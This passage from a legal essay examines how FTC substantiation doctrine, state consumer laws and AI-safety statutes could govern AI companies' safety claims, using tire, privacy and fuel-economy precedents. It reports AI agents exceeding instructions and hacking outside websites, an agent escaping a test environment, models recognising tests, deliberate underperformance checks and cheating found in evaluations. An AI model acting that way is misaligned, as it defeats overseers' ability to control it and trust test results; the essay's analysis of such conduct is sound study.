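State consumer-protection statutes resemble Section 5, and state courts often look to FTC decisions when interpreting them. Florida's statute directs courts to give the FTC's interpretations of Section 5 great weight, so Florida could argue that the FTC's substantiation rule applies to OpenAI's safety claims. Iowa's consumer fraud statute has its own substantiation rule for claims about a product's performance or benefits, and it requires the company to show that it had a reasonable basis. This favors the state more than the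 federal rule does, because the federal rule puts the burden of proof on the FTC.

Other state laws emphasize concealment more. Arizona's law prohibits hiding or omitting a material fact with the intent that others rely on the omission, whereas the FTC doesn't have to prove intent.

State and federal law differ more in their remedies than in their definitions of deception. State attorneys general can usually ask a court for civil penalties over a first violation, which the FTC generally can't. But a state ruling has a narrower reach. Nine state courts could interpret the same OpenAI statement differently, and none of their rulings would bind the FTC.

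### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

On July 1, 2026, a month after Florida sued, the FTC proposed a policy on a different kind of marketing claim. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns companies that advertise AI as accurate but steer its answers toward undisclosed aims. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump had directed the FTC to write the statement and explain how Section 5 would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models".

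The FTC starts with advertising, citing Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and similar language from OpenAI. It infers that AI companies have told consumers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output possible within technical and resource limits. In the FTC's view, consumers therefore expect this, and most rely on the answers. The agency cites a Forbes column's figure that over 90% of users do not fact-check AI output.

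The FTC concludes that if a company then secretly trains its model to pursue some other aim, it may deceive those consumers. The agency gives the example of a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts.

The proposal does not cover ordinary hallucinations, meaning wrong answers that result from a model's technical limits. But Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur. That part of the proposal is closest to the Workado case, because a company can measure an error rate and the FTC can ask for the measurements.

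Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, observes that the earlier AI cases concerned claims about what a product could do, while the rest of the proposal concerns whether a company has hidden what its product is meant to do. A company could not fully answer such a charge with accuracy tests, because a model might do well on a broad test and still have a hidden bias on a few subjects.

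A company could avoid liability by disclosing its other aims prominently enough to change what consumers expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough.

### Colorado and other state AI laws

Colorado's AI law is the FTC's main example of a state law that might push companies into deception. The original statute imposed broad duties to prevent discriminatory outcomes. In May 2026, the legislature replaced it with a version that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The FTC worries that developers who fear liability under the new law will quietly alter accurate answers to even out results between groups. Under the proposal, intending to comply with state law would not be a defense to deception.

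The agency also suggests that Section 5 preempts, or overrides, state laws that require such conduct. The FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law, so the agency relies on implied preemption, which applies when state and federal law conflict.

In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) uses the FTC's own disclosure rule against this argument. A company could adjust its model to comply with Colorado's law and tell users that it had done so, which would satisfy both laws and avoid any conflict. Arnold & Porter suggests a possible reply, that laws like Colorado's obstruct the purpose of federal law by making hidden distortion more likely. But Sayyed has the better argument, because that reply depends on companies choosing not to disclose the changes, and the state law does not require them to hide anything.

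### The dispute over the proposal

The FTC's case relies partly on familiar rules. Sayyed, who directed the agency's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, agrees that Section 5 covers AI products and that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception. When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, it asked businesses and consumers about their experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Arnold & Porter expects the agency to answer free-speech objections by arguing that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

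Sayyed mainly objects that the FTC has not shown that consumers take this promise from the ads. He considers phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" puffery. He argues that if the agency believes they imply something specific, it needs surveys or similar evidence for each company's ads, unless the meaning is clear from the ads themselves. The 90% figure may show that people rely on AI answers, but it does not show what they believe about a model's training. Sayyed also notes that the FTC's only evidence that companies secretly distort facts is a news account of one employee's remarks. He thinks the FTC should meet a standard comparable to the reasonable basis it demands from advertisers.

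The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties organization, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) disputes the idea that a language model has an accurate, unaltered state that its developer could restore. A model first learns patterns in text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and behave usefully, often using people's ratings of its answers, and at every stage they have to choose what counts as a good answer.

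The groups argue that the First Amendment protects these choices. They compare the proposal to a rule requiring newspapers that claim to report the truth to change their editorial practices or print a government-approved disclaimer. They also call the proposal viewpoint discrimination because it gives "so-called 'equity'" as an example of an aim that might distort a model's answers. In their view, the FTC should stop false claims about a product but may not use those claims to decide how a company designs a system that produces speech.

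The groups also point out that Anthropic's "safe, accurate, and secure" is a different promise from xAI's "truth-seeking". This considerably weakens the FTC's inference, because Anthropic's phrase puts safety alongside accuracy, so a reasonable reader might expect Claude to withhold some answers. The FTC partly allows for this in a footnote that exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Sayyed supports allowing safety training that matches a company's disclosed policies, but he finds no basis in deception law for exempting undisclosed safety limits while condemning other undisclosed aims.

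Civil-rights and consumer groups objected to the proposal's treatment of bias. In a joint letter, *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organizations urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center disputed the premise that correcting a system's bias makes it less accurate. If a hiring tool wrongly rates qualified women lower than men, for example, correcting the error makes the tool more accurate.

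The proposal is most persuasive where a company has secretly broken a specific promise, such as that its model uses only certain sources, and much weaker as a claim about what the whole industry has promised. The EFF group suggested that benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, could help substantiate claims that developers already choose to make. This use of evidence is closer to the existing doctrine, but the group warned that many current benchmarks do not reliably measure what they are supposed to.

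The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and as of early December the FTC is not known to have adopted a final statement. A final statement would not create new duties for companies, and courts would still decide for themselves whether Section 5 overrides a state law.

### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). By then the companies had disclosed that some of their AI agents had exceeded their instructions, reached the internet and hacked outside websites, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*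 (2026).

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, the day the eight states sued. Each is more than 50 pages long. Citing an unnamed source, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

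The request for marketing materials brings safety claims into the investigation. An agent's escape from a test environment could matter to a deception case if the company had told customers that its safeguards prevented such behavior, or kept saying so after learning otherwise. The escape alone does not deceive consumers. Internal incident reports would help the FTC establish what the company knew and when. The agency could also pursue an unfair-practices case, which does not require a misleading statement. It has not announced which theory, if any, it favors.

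The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to a CBS report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) described METR as one of the organizations under investigation. These descriptions differ, since the FTC often demands documents from organizations that it does not suspect of anything. METR's records could help check what AI companies say about outside testing. The FTC sent the October 14 demands only to OpenAI and Anthropic, and planned to send others to outside AI organizations later.

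OpenAI said that safety remained a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Reports at that point included no public statement from Anthropic.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the same day the company was pitching its planned share sale to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. The company had also predicted continued disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm this. The evidence of disproportionate scrutiny is mixed. Anthropic was the only company the FTC named as a recipient of testimony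 demands, but a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received them too, and OpenAI had received the same kind of document demand.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. He also led the Commission when it set aside the Rytr order as a burden on AI innovation, so it is unclear from his record what the agency will do with the documents. As of early December 2026, the FTC is not known to have charged any company in this investigation, or to have alleged that an AI company's claim about its model's safety lacked substantiation.

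## Whether the rule could discipline claims that a model is safe

No court or agency appears to have decided how much evidence an AI company needs before it calls a model safe, and the closest precedent is a case about tires.

### The safe tire

Between December 1967 and May 1968, Firestone ran ads for "The Safe Tire", claiming that every Firestone tire was safe, whatever its price, and that new designs passed tests "far exceeding any driving condition you'll ever encounter". The Commission took this to mean that every tire was free of defects and safe in all conditions of use. Firestone conceded that no manufacturer could guarantee a tire without defects, and the FTC's lawyers conceded that the company had taken due care and used the best tests the industry knew.

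Firestone argued that the ads promised only that it had done everything humanly and technically possible. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the Commission. Firestone's own survey hurt its case because 15.3% of tire buyers thought the ad meant that every tire was absolutely safe however they used it, or absolutely free of defects. The court would not overturn a finding of deception if the ad misled 15% of the public, or even 10%. Firestone had to drop the slogan and state beside any safety claim that tire pressure, load and wear affect safety.

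In a second ad, Firestone said that its Wide Oval tire would "stop 25% quicker". It had tested the tire in ten runs on one day, at 15 miles per hour on wet, smooth concrete. The tire stopped in an average of 53.2 feet, 29.8% less than the 75.8 feet for a narrower Firestone. The Commission did not question the test's accuracy, but objected that the ad's claim covered all roads, all weather and all regular tires, while the test covered one surface and two Firestone models. The government's expert had used five surfaces and about 65 sets of tires when developing a traction standard. The court agreed that a percentage and a comparison imply scientific testing, and upheld the Commission's finding even though it was "by no means sure" that the claim was false.

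Under the first ruling, an AI company can't defend a safety claim by showing that it worked carefully if customers reasonably read "safe" as an absolute promise. Under the second, it needs a test as broad as the claim to support a safety figure. But a chatbot user who has seen warnings about mistakes may take "safe" less literally than a tire buyer did, so the FTC would probably need to survey chatbot users.

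### Promises outside advertisements

AI companies also make safety claims in policies, blog posts and technical reports. The FTC has long enforced similar promises about data security. In August 2002 it announced a settlement with Microsoft over Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one password. Microsoft said in Passport's privacy policy that users' information was on "secure" servers in controlled facilities. The FTC alleged that such statements amounted to a claim that Microsoft took reasonable and appropriate measures to protect the data, and that this claim was false.

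The case did not depend on a break-in. Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, said, "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act." Microsoft maintained that its security had been reasonable by the industry's standards and settled without admitting a violation. According to the FTC, the order required a written security program, regular tests of the safeguards, and certification by a qualified outside professional every two years. It was to last 20 years.

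The FTC charged Microsoft with making false statements, so the case does not establish how much evidence a company needs to promise protection. The case shows that the agency will treat a policy document as a claim to consumers and that it can obtain outside assessments, though it declined to require them of Workado.

*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a post from the law firm Kelley Drye, applied this reasoning to the voluntary AI safety commitments that seven companies had just made at the White House. The post argued that the FTC could enforce them as promises to consumers, as it had when companies falsely claimed to follow the US-EU Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield data-transfer programs. It considered some of the commitments vague, but thought the commitment to internal and external testing of models was specific enough to enforce. It also conceded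 that courts have seldom tested the theory, because most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements. The FTC has since told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

### Four invented claims

The four claims below are invented.

- "Our safest model yet."
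- "Refuses 99% of harmful requests."
- "Outside experts found no dangerous capability."
- "We will not release a model above this risk level without safeguards."

A company would probably defend "our safest model yet" as puffery. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) reports that courts often accept that defense for general statements about safety. It describes an investor suit against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. The court dismissed complaints about "fully driverless", which investors would have understood to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. It let the investors challenge "Level 4" autonomy because an engineering standard defines that term.

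"Safest yet" has no such definition, but it compares the new model with identifiable products, the company's earlier models. The FTC also presumes under Section 5 that safety claims matter to buyers. The phrase is therefore better read as an objective claim, at least where the ad also discusses testing. To support it, the company would need to run the same tests on the old and new models for every danger that readers would reasonably have in mind. That could be difficult, because a new model might refuse more requests for weapons advice but be more capable of hacking when its safeguards fail. IntelliVision had the same problem with "bias", and in both cases the company could fix it by stating what it measured.

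"Refuses 99% of harmful requests" is an objective claim, and under *Firestone* the percentage also implies a test. The six factors mostly favor requiring stronger evidence. The claim concerns safety, and users can't check it without sending the model many dangerous requests. The product answers questions on almost any subject, including some where a wrong answer could kill. A false figure might persuade a school to give the model to children. But a true figure helps cautious buyers choose, which is a reason not to demand perfect evidence. Cost is a weak reason for accepting less evidence, since a company can run thousands of written requests through a model cheaply, though having specialists spend weeks trying to defeat the safeguards costs more. Expert opinion gives the least guidance, because experts have no agreed list of harmful requests.

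A reasonable basis would probably be a documented test of the version on sale, with realistic requests and attempts to get around the safeguards. The company should also report results by type of danger, because a model could refuse 99% of requests overall and still answer half of those about poisons, if poisons made up a small part of the test. Sample size matters less for an overall refusal rate near 99%, since ten failures in 1,000 representative requests would put the true rate between about 98.2% and 99.5%.

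"Outside experts found no dangerous capability" is an establishment claim. To make it, a company needs a finding by qualified outsiders who had enough access to discover the capability if it existed, and it must report that finding accurately. In 1974 the FTC charged Chrysler with misrepresenting fuel-economy tests by *Popular Science*. The tests had also shown some Chrysler cars using more gas than comparable Chevrolet Novas (*Chrysler Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*, D.C. Cir. 1977).

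Outside reviews of AI models are often too hedged to support such a slogan. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, with access to the model and some information from the company. It was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a different review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because readers cannot know whether the company has blocked a less favorable review elsewhere. An ad that cites outside experts should disclose such terms.

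The last claim is a promise about future conduct. It becomes deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or breaks it while customers still rely on it. It also implies that the company can measure the risk level and has safeguards that work, and the company needs evidence for both now. A company could break such a promise without noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. The FTC does not have to prove intent, so a similar gap could make an unqualified promise of safeguards deceptive. The company could also change the threshold, and if it may revise the promise, it should say so when making it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to its thresholds for automated research and for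 biological and chemical weapons.

### How many clean tests a rare failure requires

A 99% refusal rate is low for requests that could lead to mass deaths. A company might instead claim that its model fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 dangerous requests, and that it has seen no failures in testing.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand tests without a failure therefore support only a claim of fewer than 3 failures in 1,000. To support "fewer than 1 in 100,000", the company needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 474,000 tests to support the same claim.

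Computers can run that many tests, but it is harder to make the tests independent and representative of real use, as the formula requires. If a company writes 300 dangerous requests and rewords each one a thousand times, it has 300,000 tests but far less information than 300,000 independent tests would provide, because the model will tend to handle all versions of a request alike. Real attackers also do not choose requests at random. They search for one that works, then reuse and share it. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how long that search would take.

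Unlike a tire, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. If a model changes its behavior during tests, running more tests of the same kind will reduce the statistical uncertainty in the result without correcting the error.

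Evaluators can look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that this review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and also revealed many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR expected the method to need considerable work as models improve. A company that relies on safety tests should have similar evidence, and getting it will usually require access to the model's reasoning and training.

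### Statements made to the public but not to buyers

Some important safety claims may lie outside consumer law. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR later read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

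The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about a doubling of the pace of progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

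If the August sentence appeared in an ad, it might support a charge that the company left out a doubt it had expressed in private. The case would be hard to make because 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high. The larger difficulty is that few people choose a chatbot based on how fast its maker's research is moving. The statement would be more likely to matter to investors, and securities law covers what companies tell them.

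The First Amendment is another obstacle. Courts protect research and public debate more than commercial speech. To decide whether a text is commercial speech, they consider whether it is an ad, refers to a product and has an economic motive. A risk report published for policymakers may receive the fuller protection even if it also helps sales. However, the FTC can act when a company repeats a finding from that report on a product page. In *POM*, the FTC objected to the company's use of its studies to sell juice.

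### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers statements whether or not they appear in ads. It prohibits developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk, according to the online summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own published safety framework. The law exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators added this exemption while cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

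SB 53 fits the August dispute better than Section 5 does, because Anthropic made the statement in a report on catastrophic risk. But the state would have to show that the statement was false or misleading, not just unsupported. Evidence would still matter under the law's exception, which requires more than good faith. A company that sincerely believed an unsupported statement might still have to show that the belief was reasonable. Anthropic could cite its private estimate of just below two.

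SB 53 is weaker on verification. ARI (2025), an advocacy group, objects that the law has no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments and no standards for how good those commitments must be. Employees can partly make up for the lack of verification. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law protects those who report materially false statements about a company's framework.

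New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Pao and colleagues explain that developers will have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and give the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. Developers will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in the confidential filings.

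Those filings could help authorities check what companies say elsewhere. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023, the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. The court in the investors' suit compared that account with what Cruise had to tell regulators, and found that the two differed enough for the claims to proceed.

### Harm to people who never bought the product

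Deception law protects people who rely on a claim, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon may never have used the model. The FTC could still have a case, because it does not have to prove injury and some buyers care whether a product endangers others.

The objection is stronger against the remedy. A company can usually comply with a substantiation order by withdrawing the claim, and then sell the same model with the same dangers. The order in *Firestone* changed what the company said about its tires but did not require it to make safer ones. The FTC can sometimes require more, as it did in the Passport order, which made Microsoft run a security program. But that program protected users' own data, and an order to protect strangers from a model would go well beyond that.

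### Who decides what proof is enough

In *POM*, medical experts could tell the court what evidence their field required. AI safety has no equivalent of the randomized trial, so a company could argue that any demand for a particular kind of evidence is arbitrary.

Experts can still say when evidence is too weak. METR (2026) agreed with an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low, but found the supporting evidence inadequate. It criticized the use of a staff survey because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The court took a similar position in *Firestone*, that a claim could be true and still lack adequate support. Where experts disagree about how much evidence is enough, a company can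 describe the test it ran and the test's limits, and leave out the word "safe".

A set of voluntary commitments might supply a common standard. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump agreed on safety measures that included independent audits and protections against unintended system access (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December the six signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

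These commitments do not yet amount to an expert benchmark. Passport's assessor had to use procedures generally accepted in the profession, and AI safety auditors have few such procedures. If each company writes its own minimum standards, an auditor may confirm only that the company met a target it chose for itself. Shared, published standards would be more useful to the FTC, because an advertised claim of compliance with them would be as easy to test as "Level 4". Even now, a signatory that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor would face an ordinary deception charge.

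### Whether companies would say less

A stricter rule on safety claims could lead companies to say less about safety. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's liability risk gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Advice from Pao and colleagues supports this concern. They suggest that companies use plain, nontechnical language in public until the industry agrees on definitions, because plaintiffs are less likely to be able to measure such language against a standard. A lawyer following that advice would remove "refuses 99% of harmful requests" and keep "our safest model yet".

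The substantiation doctrine governs only the claims that companies choose to make, so it cannot compel them to speak about safety. The state laws partly address this limit by requiring frameworks and reports, although SB 53 lets companies redact them if they justify the redactions. The FTC could also reduce the incentive to be vague by treating "safest yet" as a factual claim and by accepting modest, well-described test results without demanding certainty.

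### Who would bring a case

All of this depends on someone choosing to enforce the law. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, and the FTC's latest AI proposal is mostly about altered outputs. Arnold & Porter warns that the proposal may leave companies unsure how to reconcile it with their own responsible-AI commitments. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is now a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the auditing deadlines with the companies. He is well placed to know what they promised, but he might be reluctant to sue over a voluntary program he helps run.

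State attorneys general are the main alternative to FTC enforcement, and nine of them are already suing OpenAI. Under Iowa's substantiation rule, a state court could be the first to decide what evidence a safety claim needs.
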